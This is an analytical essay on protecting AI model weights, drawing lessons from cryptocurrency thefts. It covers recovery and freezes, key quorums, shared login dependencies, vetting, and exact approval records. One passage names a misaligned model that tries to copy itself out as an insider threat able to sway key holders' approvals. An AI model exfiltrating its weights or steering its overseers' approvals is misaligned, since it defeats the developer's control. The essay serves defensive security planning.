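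Under both sets of rules, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers a theft, so a company that never notices one has nothing to report. A company with better monitoring will have more to report than a careless one, and could look worse as a result. The public may learn little from the reports that are filed. California keeps individual reports out of public records and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, and the EU code doesn't require companies to publish their reports.

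### What the lack of known thefts proves

Anyone can count custody thefts reasonably well, because the coins move in public and a firm like Arkham can find an uncounted theft years later. The causes are harder to count, because information about them comes largely from what the victims disclose.

For weights, even the number of thefts is uncertain. If there have been N thefts and each has an independent chance d of becoming public, the probability that the public knows of none is

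(1 − d)ᴺ.

Suppose model weights have been stolen five times. If each theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so silence would be strong evidence against five thefts. If each had only a 10% chance, the probability of hearing about none would be 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Suppose someone initially thinks five thefts and no thefts are equally likely. In the 10% case, hearing of none should lower their estimate of the chance of five only from 50% to 37%, which is 0.59 / (1 + 0.59).

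Nobody knows the real value of d, but it is probably low for a theft by a government that keeps the weights to itself. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore weak evidence that such thefts are rare. It is stronger evidence that nobody has broken in, stolen a frontier model and posted it online, because people would have noticed.

The known leaks are also a misleading sample of how thieves work. They overrepresent researchers and customers who share files too freely, as in the Meta and Mistral leaks, because these people publish what they take. A spy who copied weights through a hijacked server would not appear in the sample, so the known leaks can make this kind of sharing look like the main danger.

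A developer can measure part of d. It could ask a trusted team to smuggle out a harmless file the size of its model, without warning the security staff, and record whether and how quickly anyone noticed. If the staff missed eight of ten attempts, the developer could take little comfort in never having detected a real one.

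## What can be recovered after a theft?

After a cryptocurrency theft, the token's issuer or the people who run its blockchain can sometimes freeze the stolen coins. An AI developer has similar control over stolen weights only if the thief took an encrypted file without its key. Once a thief has a complete, readable copy, nobody can take it back.

### Who can stop stolen coins

USDT and USDC, the two largest dollar tokens, exist as programs on a blockchain. Each program records how many tokens every address holds and checks a list of blocked addresses before each transfer. The issuers, Tether for USDT and Circle for USDC, can add an address to their lists at any time. Once a thief's address is on the list, the program rejects the thief's transfers, even though the thief still has a valid signing key.

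Tether can also destroy the blocked tokens and issue new ones to the victim. According to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), Circle's program has no such function, and Tether has returned about $1.2 billion after past incidents.

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer. Transfers of coins like these can be blocked only if the computers that process transactions reject them, which is easier on some blockchains than others. On Sui, a transfer needs approval from validators representing more than two-thirds of the staked coins (coins put up as security), so validators representing one-third can block it.

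In May 2025 a thief exploited a flaw in Cetus, an exchange that runs as a program on Sui, and took about $223 million. The thief moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from the thief's addresses, which trapped the other $162 million. A vote weighted by staked coins approved returning the money, with 90.9% in favor. A software update then moved the trapped coins, without the thief's signature, to a wallet shared by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm.

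Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, gives a similar power to a 12-member Security Council, which can change the network's software in an emergency if nine members sign. Basis Desk reports that after the Binance theft, the council used this power to move 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, out of the attackers' address. Binance cannot get these coins until Arbitrum's token holders vote to release them.

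A cryptocurrency's community can also agree to change the ledger. In June 2016 an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The fund's own rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the stolen ether to a program from which investors could withdraw their money. A minority kept running the old software, and their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic, where nobody reversed the theft.

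That delay made the reversal possible. Some people wanted Ethereum to undo the Bybit theft too, but developers said this was impractical. The thieves were already passing the ether through other services, so a reversal would have disrupted the transactions of uninvolved people.

Without help from a network, a victim can recover bitcoin or ether only if someone obtains the thief's signing key. In 2022, US investigators searched a suspect's cloud storage and found the keys to about 94,000 bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. In October 2025, the US government said it held about 127,000 bitcoin but did not explain how it had obtained them. Blockchain analysts matched those coins to the LuBian theft.

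### How much victims get back

| Theft | Taken | Frozen or recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether | All of it, through a change to the ledger | 100% |
| Ronin, 2022 | $620 million | At least $36 million, seized by the US and Norway | 6% |
| Harmony, 2022 | $100 million | About $2.6 million, frozen by exchanges | 3% |
| Multichain, 2023 | $125 million | About $65 million, frozen by Circle and Tether | 52% |
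| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | The share frozen by April 2025 | 4% |
| Cetus, May 2025 | $223 million | $162 million, frozen by validators and released after a vote | 73% |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.34 billion | About $2.85 billion, mostly frozen by issuers | 45% |

How much can be recovered depends far more on which coins the thief took than on how hard the victim tried to get them back. About half of Multichain's losses were in USDC, which Circle could block. Bybit lost ether and tokens tied to ether, and the thieves quickly exchanged the tokens. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive reported that 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% could no longer be traced, and only 4% was frozen.

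Based on figures in *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (Crypto Research Regulation Lab, 2026), Tether and Circle froze about $2.6 billion of the $2.85 billion. Two issuers of smaller dollar tokens, Ripple and World Liberty Financial, froze another $68 million.

Tether first froze stolen tokens 37 minutes after the attackers emptied the main Ethereum wallet, and Circle did so three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that the attackers meanwhile moved $500 million in dollar tokens to one wallet and, in nearly 20 minutes, swapped $325 million of it for ether worth $285 million. They gave up 12% of the value to get a token that no issuer could freeze. The freezes caught the remaining $175 million. Freezes half an hour earlier might also have saved most of the $325 million, which was about 5% of the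 total loss.

Victims do not automatically get frozen money back. By 23 November, US authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The department had also gone to court to forfeit $1.1 billion, which would transfer ownership to the government. Victims can ask for forfeited money only once the forfeiture is complete (Stone, *Binance Hack Money*, 2026). Binance is also pursuing the money in Abu Dhabi, where a court has reportedly ordered 18 companies to keep stolen tokens locked (Unchained, *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen*, 2026).

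The first major return came five weeks after the theft, when Binance recovered $28 million with help from the company BitGo (The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026)). This sum is 0.4% of the loss and is probably the $27.8 million that World Liberty Financial had frozen, since the amounts nearly match. Recovering the rest could take years, judging by Multichain's case. In late 2025, more than two years after that theft, Multichain's liquidators were still trying to obtain the USDC that Circle had frozen.

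Another $2.35 billion from Binance was still at addresses linked to the theft in late November, mainly in ether and bitcoin, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). That included all the bitcoin taken directly from the exchange. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Binance is using bitcoin transactions to send notice of its court orders to such addresses. A notice cannot stop a transfer, but it may make an exchange more reluctant to accept the coins.

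Santi (2026), in *Crypto*, objects to companies having the power to freeze money, calling it private justice with no judge or deadline, and points out that issuers keep earning interest while the tokens are frozen. A mistaken freeze could leave someone unable to pay their rent. The Abu Dhabi order partly addresses Santi's objection by putting a court in charge, but it came almost three weeks after the freezes. A court that had to approve each freeze in advance would probably have been too slow to stop the attackers.

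Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, treats the recovery as a test of how decentralised the network is. Nine members of Arbitrum's council can move a thief's coins without the key, so they can also move anyone else's. A thief who took over nine members would have the same power.

### If the thief has only an encrypted file

If a thief has copied an encrypted weight file but not its decryption key, the developer can make the file permanently unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. The common claim that nobody can freeze stolen weights is therefore too broad. The US standards agency NIST recognises this method of erasing data and calls it cryptographic erase. It works better than a freeze on stolen coins, because no issuer has to agree and the thief cannot avoid it by moving the file.

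The developer still needs its own model, so it has to do things in the right order:

1. The key holders release the old key to a clean machine, which decrypts the developer's copy and encrypts it again with a new key.
2. The developer checks that the new file opens.
3. The holders destroy their shares of the old key, including any backups.

With a 3-of-5 quorum, three holders must destroy their shares so that only two remain, too few to reveal anything. For a t-of-n quorum, n − t + 1 holders must do so. If the thief already has one share, only one of the other four can safely remain.

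Giving the holders new shares of the same key would not be enough to protect the stolen file. That key would still open the file, so a thief who later collected three of the new shares could read it.

A developer that encrypts its file keys with a master key has more to replace, because the thief may have copied the file's encrypted key along with the file. The developer has to use the master key to recover the keys to its other files, then destroy the master key as well.

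A thief who keeps the encrypted file and waits for better computers is still unlikely to decrypt it. Trying every 256-bit key is far beyond any foreseeable machine, and the best known quantum method would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

The main uncertainty is whether the thief lacks the key. Records of each key release can help settle this. If the key went only to machines the thief never reached, the developer has good reason to think that destroying it will keep the stolen weights unreadable. If the thief controlled one of those machines, the developer should assume the thief can read the weights.

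### If the thief can read the weights

A thief who copies only part of a model's weights may get much less than a proportional share of its value. Each token passes through all of the model's layers in turn, so a copy with 60% of the weights will usually produce nonsense.

A thief who gets only part of a model may be able to repair it. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al., 2024) found that some open models could lose up to half their layers and, after brief retraining, still answer multiple-choice questions almost as accurately. The researchers chose which layers to remove, and a thief who expected to be interrupted could likewise copy the most useful layers first. A developer should therefore not assume that half a model is worthless.

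Once a thief has a complete copy of the weights, changing the decryption key doesn't help, and the developer can only try to make the copy less useful. Each way of doing this works better against ordinary criminals than against a state.

**Hardware.** A 1 TB model fits on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars, too much for most hobbyists but not for a company. A thief can also rent a server, but the cloud provider can close the account. That is the closest equivalent to an issuer freezing stolen tokens, though the thief keeps the file and can look for another provider. A state can use its own data centres. Export controls on chips may limit how many copies it can run, which matters much more if it wants thousands of copies to do research than if it wants one to help design a weapon.

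**Takedown notices.** After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted it or helped people download it, but copies continued to circulate. Such notices rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights, since a computer produces them. Trade secret law may fit better, but it protects much less once a file is public. Neither kind of law helps against an intelligence service that keeps the file to itself.

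The threat of prosecution and prison may deter an employee who lives in the developer's country. In 2021 the United States charged three North Korean military hackers with conspiring to steal and extort more than $1.3 billion. None is known to have been arrested, and thefts blamed on North Korea have since become larger.

**Better models.** A stolen model loses commercial value as rivals catch up. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well on many tests. Someone who stole GPT-4 on its release day would have had about a 16-month lead over anyone who waited for a free equivalent. This is the only one of the four that works against a state without its cooperation, but it works slowly, and 16 months is a long time if the model can speed up weapons work or AI research. The thief can also train the stolen model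 further.

A stolen model does not become less capable with age. If it can help someone make a biological weapon today, it can still do so in three years. The theft may matter less by then if defences have improved or similar models have become freely available.

### Paying for the damage

Binance protected its customers from the theft even though it had not recovered most of the money. In EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the company promises to absorb the loss. It says it replaced all the affected assets by 13 November, using company money, its emergency fund and an insurance fund from its futures business.

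The emergency fund held 15,000 bitcoin, worth about $1.2 billion at the time of the theft. That would have covered less than a fifth of the loss, so Binance's promise depended mostly on the company's other money. Bybit also covered its loss within three days, using loans, deposits and ether purchases.

Replacing stolen coins compensates customers because one bitcoin is as good as another. It does not undo the harm to everyone else, since the thief keeps any coins that nobody has frozen. The FBI says North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to fund the regime's illicit activities.

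If an AI developer's model weights are stolen, most of the harm could fall on people who were never its customers. Insurance could repay the developer's training costs or replace some of its lost income, although a policy might not cover thefts by the most serious attackers. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

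No insurance policy could cover the damage from the worst uses of a stolen model. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, more than 2,000 times the Binance loss. Few thefts of weights, if any, would lead to a disaster on that scale, but a developer's reserve could not cover one, and compensation would not undo the deaths.

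### Prevention or recovery?

A company can estimate what recovery is worth to it by multiplying the chance of a theft (p), the loss (L) and the share it expects to recover (r):

value of recovery = p × r × L.

If better security lowers the chance of a theft by d, its value is

value of prevention = d × (1 − r) × L.

The factor 1 − r appears because preventing a theft saves only what the company would not have recovered anyway. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of losing $1 billion, and better security would halve that chance.

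| Share recovered | Value of recovery per year | Value of halving the chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, as at Binance if all the frozen money comes back | $9 million | $5.5 million |
| 4%, as at Bybit | $0.8 million | $9.6 million |
| 1%, an assumption for readable weights | $0.2 million | $9.9 million |

A custodian that holds many dollar tokens should therefore spend substantially on tracing, lawyers and fast contact with issuers, while one that holds mostly ether has much less to gain from doing so. The Binance figure may be too optimistic for the victim, since little has come back so far, but it leaves out the public benefit of keeping the money from North Korea.

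An AI developer should put most of its money into prevention. It still needs a plan for destroying keys, which costs little and keeps the weights unreadable if the thief has only an encrypted file. It also needs to find out how the thief got in before the next model is ready, and to warn governments and companies that could prepare for misuse. None of these steps recovers a readable copy, but they may reduce the harm.

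Stopping a theft partway counts as prevention here if the thief has not yet copied enough of the model to repair the incomplete copy. Suppose a limit on outbound data makes a full copy take ten days, and the developer's staff stop half of all thieves early enough. That halves the chance of losing the model, so in this example it is worth $9.9 million a year, the same as a defence that keeps half of all thieves out.

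## How independent must the key holders be?

A quorum works only if an attacker has to break in separately for each share. If one break-in yields enough shares, the number of holders makes no difference. In a 3-of-5 quorum, then, no single password system, supplier or manager should give an attacker power over three holders.

### Counting break-ins at Ronin

Ronin required signatures from five of its nine validators, but an attacker could get all five by breaking into one company, Sky Mavis. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, and an old approval let it use Axie DAO's signature as the fifth. Without that approval, the attacker would have needed a second break-in.

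Ronin's *Back to Building* explains where that approval came from. In November 2021 the network had so many users that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

Suppose that each organisation has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others, and that an intruder gets every signature the organisation can produce.

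| Who controls the nine validators | Break-ins needed | Chance of losing five signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate organisations | Five | 0.003% |
| Sky Mavis has four, and five others have one each | Two | 1.1% |
| The same, but Sky Mavis can also use one of the others' signatures | One | 5% |

In the last case, the nine validators protect the money no better than a single key at Sky Mavis would.

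After the theft, Ronin increased its validators to 11. It planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators helps only if other organisations run the new ones and the required number of signatures rises too.

### How one shared system changes the odds

The same calculation works for the holders of a decryption key. With a 3-of-5 quorum and a chance p that an attacker compromises each holder, the chance of losing the quorum is

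10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms cover the loss of exactly three, four and five holders. If p is 5%, the total is 0.12%.

Now suppose that all five holders log in through the same provider, and that an attacker has a 2% chance of taking it over and getting all five shares. The chance of losing the quorum becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 = 0.021,

or 2.1%, which is about 18 times higher. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the login provider. A 5-of-9 quorum would hardly help, because the chance would still be 2.0%.

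These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can collect shares throughout the period. Replacing the shares every month would make that harder, because old shares don't work with new ones. But even holders with no system in common are rarely independent, since an attacker who fools one will try the same trick on the rest.

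The developer doesn't have to eliminate every shared system, but it matters how many holders each one reaches.

| Login arrangement for a 3-of-5 quorum | Chance of losing the quorum |
|---|---|
| No shared provider | 0.12% |
| Two holders share a provider | 0.40% |
| Three providers, serving two, two and one | 0.80% |
| All five share a provider | 2.1% |

An attacker needs three shares, so taking over a single provider is enough if it serves three holders but not if it serves two.

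### What holders in an AI company share

When reviewing a custodian, Rivas looks for "single points of compromise", such as the administrator of the login system. Five employees of an AI company would probably share several such points.

| What the holders share | How it could expose several shares | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | An executive orders them all to approve | Give some shares to other organisations |
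| Manager | One person can threaten several careers | Choose holders from different departments |
| Laptops | An intruder uses the company's device-management system to install malware | Use separate devices only for approvals, outside that system |
| Login system | An administrator resets their passwords | Use physical security keys that the administrator cannot replace |
| Software updates | One malicious update reaches everyone | Use different products, or install updates on different days |
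| AI coding tools | One hijacked tool acts on several computers | Keep these tools off the approval devices |

In 2022 the Lapsus$ group got into Okta, which manages logins for thousands of companies, through one of Okta's contractors. Okta's final investigation found that the intruders had reached only two customers. RAND says they gained access to 366 companies, but that was Okta's early estimate of how many customers might be affected. A company that relied on Okta to log in all its key holders would still have had little control over whether it was one of the two.

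Using different products costs money and can introduce mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues want critical components to come from a range of suppliers where feasible. They are stricter about the links between sites, where traffic must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's device isn't enough to expose it. The government guidance they build on warns that using more varied products makes a system more complex and may lead to configuration errors. An AI developer might therefore use different products only for the few devices that hold key shares.

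AI tools need particular care. Binance's attackers used an internal AI tool while breaking into two developers' systems. At an AI company, all five key holders may use the same assistant, which may even run on the weights they are guarding. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. If every holder asks that model whether a request looks safe, all five approvals depend on its judgment.

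RAND asks developers to maintain separate layers of defence, each of which should hold even if an attacker has beaten all the others. It calls for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and says testers should attack each one separately. A developer could test the independence of its quorum in the same way, by giving a test team two holders' shares and the login administrator's password and seeing whether the team can get a third share.

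### Should outsiders hold shares?

Giving one of five shares to an outside organisation barely reduces the risk from a shared login system. The four employees who hold the other shares still use it, so an attacker who takes it over gets four shares, and the chance of losing the quorum stays at 2.1%.

The developer could improve on this by giving three of the five shares to separate outside organisations. If only the two employees use the same login system, the chance falls to 0.40%. But the three outsiders could then decrypt the weights without the company's agreement.

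Alternatively, the developer could require one outsider's share. It would split the key into two numbers that add up to it, give one to the outsider, and divide the other among its employees with a 3-of-5 quorum. An attacker would need both numbers. If the outsider has a 5% chance of a break-in and shares no systems with the company, the overall chance is 5% of 2.1%, or about 0.11%. This almost exactly cancels the effect of the shared login system. However, the outsider could block every release of the key, and if it lost its number, the company would lose the key.

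**An auditor** has its own managers and systems, and a reason to ask awkward questions. But the developer pays its fees, and it may be a small organisation with weaker security than the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven risks in letting outside evaluators work with closed models, including stolen credentials and access that persists, as Sky Mavis's old approval did. Giving an auditor a key share is safer than giving it the weights, because one share reveals nothing. An auditor whose share is required could delay a product launch, so the contract would have to specify when it may refuse.

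**A cloud provider** has staff on duty at all hours and long experience of guarding keys. But if it also hosts the model, an intruder in its systems might gain access to both a key share and the machine that decrypts the weights. The provider may also have its own commercial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services, develop AI models and have invested in other AI developers. Such a provider could use its share as leverage in a dispute over prices or contracts. A developer would do better to choose a provider that doesn't run its model.

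**A government body** can offer help that a company cannot buy, including investigators with legal powers and warnings from intelligence agencies. But it could also shut down a commercial service by withholding its share, or pressure the other holders. RAND cautions that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that companies will find weights much harder to protect where intelligence services use state power at home. Five holders at five companies in one country are independent of each other, but the same government can send orders to all five at once. A holder abroad would reduce that risk but give a second government some influence.

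For most developers, an auditor or specialist custodian with a compulsory share seems the best of these options, as long as the contract limits its veto and someone keeps a protected backup. A government share makes more sense for a model that the government already treats as a national security matter.

### Two people, carefully chosen

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on cryptography, but it would also require two people to authorise any operation on the weights. At least one must be a "custodian", who holds the highest of five clearance levels. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort. Everyone else, including employees one level below, must stay with a custodian who logs what they do.

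The size of the group matters as much as the number who must agree. Suppose each authorised person has a 1% chance of secretly working for an attacker. If any two of three people can approve an operation, the chance that the group includes at least two such people is 0.03%. If any two of twenty can, it is 1.7%, more than 50 times higher. Two dishonest employees who don't know about each other may never cooperate, but an intelligence service that recruited both could introduce them. The guidance behind the SL5 draft suggests rotating the pairs who approve operations to make collusion harder.

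Vetting is supposed to reduce that 1%. The draft has every employee fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's form for security clearance applicants. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the applicant and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees with more access must also report foreign contacts and travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

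Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and give this as a reason for requiring two people. In March 2026 they left open whether a company could vet its staff well enough without government help. A later working copy of the rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, says a formal partnership with the government gives the strongest assurance, though it might need new laws. Companies could use the private scheme without the government, but would benefit greatly from government information. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise proposes a national programme that includes personnel security.

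So private vetting alone probably isn't enough against the most capable states. Government vetting isn't reliable either. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, who spied from within the FBI.

Vetting key holders also creates records that attackers may want to steal. According to RAND, hackers based in China broke into the US government's personnel office and accessed tens of millions of SF-86 records. These forms describe debts, relatives abroad and other details that could help someone bribe or threaten an employee. An AI company that collects similar forms from its key holders should not keep them all in its ordinary personnel system.

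### Thieves and states

We can learn a lot from the custody thefts about deception and shared systems, but much less about attackers who bribe or threaten several key holders at once. North Korea's hackers work for a state and are patient, as the five months of preparation at Binance showed. But they want money, and if one exchange is too difficult, they can rob another. A government that wants one particular model has fewer alternatives and more reason to persist.

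Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. They assume these people have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access their state has built up over decades. North Korea could afford that budget, since its hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit alone. It may therefore differ from the assumed attacker more in skills, existing access and aims than in money.

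RAND lists several ways such an attacker could get access through people. The attacker could bribe employees, threaten their families, or train agents to apply for sensitive jobs. It could also invest in the company and use its influence to demand access. It could hide its identity, for example by posing as a campaigner for openness when approaching an employee who thinks the company is too secretive.

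Less capable attackers use some of these methods too. US prosecutors have charged North Koreans with using false identities to get remote jobs at American companies. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized a co-founder of Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom.

Against a sufficiently strong attacker, a quorum can even make theft more likely.

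| Chance of compromising each holder | One holder | 3-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five holders greatly reduces the risk when each is likely to resist, but if each is likely to give in, the attacker can fail with two and still succeed. The 90% row is an extreme case, but an attacker with $1 billion could spend more than $300 million on each of three holders.

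A quorum has another advantage that the table leaves out, because every extra person the attacker approaches might report the attempt. If each holder has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does falls from 70% when the attacker approaches one holder to 34% when they approach three. RAND recommends making such reports easy and, at SL5, providing bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people with sensitive access.

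Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how much any of this would achieve. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### When the holders lose the key

Requiring all five holders gives the lowest chance of theft in the table, but it makes the key easy to lose. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its election because all three trustees had to help decrypt the result and one had lost their key, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in its announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*. It decided to require only two of the three trustees in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel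 Election Results*.

Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of a break-in and a 2% chance of losing their share.

| Quorum | Chance of theft | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 9.6% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.03% |

By requiring only two of its three trustees instead of all three, the association made accidental loss about 50 times less likely but theft nearly 60 times more likely. A 5-of-7 quorum would have made both less likely than under 3-of-3, but it requires finding seven suitable people.

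A shared dependency can lock key holders out as well as let an attacker in. In November 2017 someone accidentally took control of a program on Ethereum and deleted it. Nearly 600 multisignature wallets made by the company Parity relied on that program. Their owners still had all their keys but lost access to about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million, which is still stuck. Similarly, five key holders for an AI model could all lose their shares if the same faulty update erased their devices.

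An AI developer that lost its decryption key might not notice at once, because machines already running the model would continue until they restarted. No new ones could start. The developer might try to copy the weights from a running machine, but this should be impossible if it had followed RAND's advice for SL4, because the program in the secure enclave must not be able to output the weights. The developer would then have to train the model again.

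A backup avoids this but gives thieves another target. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers reach weights. The backup therefore needs at least as much protection as the original, and it can have more, because nobody needs it in a hurry. For example, the developer could encrypt a second copy with a different key and give shares of that key to seven other people, five of whom must agree to use it. In this example, the backup would add only 0.0006 percentage points to the risk of theft. The separate key also lets the developer destroy the main key after a theft without losing its own model.

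The two groups must not depend on the same login system, building or device supplier, or one accident could still affect both. The developer should also check every few months that each holder's share still works. The association learned that a key was lost only when it had to count the votes. If a developer discovers a missing share while the other four still work, it can issue five new ones.

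## What exactly should the quorum approve, and how fast can approval be withdrawn?

The key holders should approve only a specific program loading a specific model on listed machines, for a stated purpose and a limited time. At Bybit, the signers approved a different instruction from the one on their screens. Approval should also expire automatically. The attackers' permission at Binance kept working for almost four hours.

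### Tying a yes to an exact action

Three people at Bybit thought they were approving a payment, but the transaction replaced the wallet's program. Dfns, which sells wallet software, traces the theft to "a critical change to one transaction parameter". That parameter determined whether the wallet made a payment or ran someone else's code with the wallet's authority. At Binance, the signing service obtained valid signatures for withdrawals that no customer had requested.

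A quorum over weights could fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer asks the holders to "load the model for testing", and three of them send their key shares. If they have approved only those words, an intruder who has compromised the requesting software can have the key sent to a different machine, or load the weights into a different program and keep them there after the test.

The holders' devices can prevent this by tying each share to a detailed record of the request. Each device calculates a fingerprint of the whole record and encrypts it together with the holder's share, so that only the approved enclave can decrypt them. The enclave program calculates the fingerprint of the record it has received and rejects any share that came with a different one. If someone changes "eight hours" to "eight weeks" after the first holder has approved, the program rejects that holder's share.

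MPC wallets already use a similar technique within a signing session. *Deploying MPC in the Wild* (Urban, 2026) describes how Dfns numbers the messages between key-share holders and ties each one to a single session. An intruder who controls the network can block messages but can't reuse them in another session. Neither this technique nor the MPC quorum itself shows whether a customer asked for the payment.

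### A sample approval record

The table shows what a developer might record for one day of safety tests. The requesting software can fill in the record but performs none of the checks.

| Field | Sample entry | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Number 4127, valid once | Each holder's device keeps its own list of used numbers |
| Model | Version 3, with the fingerprint of the encrypted file | The enclave calculates the file's fingerprint before decrypting it |
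| Program | Test server 2.4, with its code fingerprint | Each device compares the attestation with its own list of approved programs |
| Machines | Two servers in building 1, identified by processor | Each device uses a list that data-centre staff made when they installed the servers |
| Session keys | One new public key from each server's enclave | The processor's signature ties the key to the enclave |
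| Purpose | Biosecurity tests, no customers | A holder phones the head of testing |
| Outbound data | At most 2 GB, to the results server only | Network equipment outside the servers enforces the limit |
| Expiry | Eight hours after release | The enclave program counts the time and erases the weights |
| Approvals | Three of five holders | The enclave cannot rebuild the key from fewer shares |

A code fingerprint is often 64 characters long, and few people would notice if one character in the middle changed. The holder's device should therefore look up the fingerprint and display something like "Test server 2.4, approved 28 November", or a warning that it doesn't recognise the program. The device must produce this text itself, because a description supplied by the requesting software could mislead holders in the same way that the screen fooled Bybit's signers.

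An intruder who controls a server may be able to set its clock back to keep an approval from expiring. The enclave program should therefore get the time from the holders or use a timer that the rest of the machine cannot change, which some processors provide.

Purpose is the hardest field to check. The head of testing can confirm that a test is scheduled, but nobody can confirm what the engineer will do once the model is running. The developer can reduce this problem by limiting the other fields to what the stated purpose requires. A test program that accepts only a fixed list of prompts, on two servers that can send out only 2 GB, would be of little use for secretly running the model as a service.

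### What an exact approval can still miss

Suppose Test server 2.4 has a bug, and a specially written prompt makes it include part of its memory in the answer. The program's fingerprint is correct because nobody has altered it, so the request passes every check in the table. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this risk by minimizing the software in a weight enclave and requiring tests before anyone signs it. If the tests miss the bug, the outbound limit still slows the theft.

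Approvals that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. The SL5 draft describes "composition attacks", in which an intruder leaks data by combining small authorised operations on a chip. An intruder could combine a quorum's decisions in the same way. In March the holders might let a test program save a copy of its memory to shared storage whenever it crashes. In April they might let a backup program copy that storage to another building. Neither request mentions moving weights, but an intruder who can crash the test program can now get them out of the building.

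Binance lost 823 million USDC through a combination of this kind. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that the Binance 14 wallet controlled a second account, which had a rule that only Binance 14 could move its money. The rule was reasonable while Binance controlled the wallet. But when the attackers' program gained permission to act for Binance 14, the rule let them empty the second account too.

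Reviewers cannot check every combination by hand. Forty approved operations form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, before counting different orders. A simpler approach is to restrict where data can go. The developer could label all output from a weight enclave as sensitive and bar all other programs from moving it out until a separate check clears it.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, is a precedent for Thiergart and colleagues' idea of checking the whole sequence of operations, at least for those that run on the chip. In that design, the chip's own firmware does the checking. Merging operations into larger units doesn't depend on the chip's manufacturer but may take more programming. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method is practical for everything a developer does with weights, including training and research into how a model works.

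### The software that reaches the quorum

Binance's attackers reached the signing service with a container deployment token, a credential for starting programs on a company's servers, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Details $6.34B Hot Wallet Exploit Path* (2026). That one stolen credential was apparently enough to start a program that could request signatures, no matter how many key shares each signature needed.

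Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a report for Japan's financial regulator, had described this kind of attack four months earlier. It found that some thieves had tampered with the software around the keys rather than the keys themselves. They changed what signers saw, the code that prepared transactions, or the pipeline that builds and installs programs, and the normal signing process then approved the theft.

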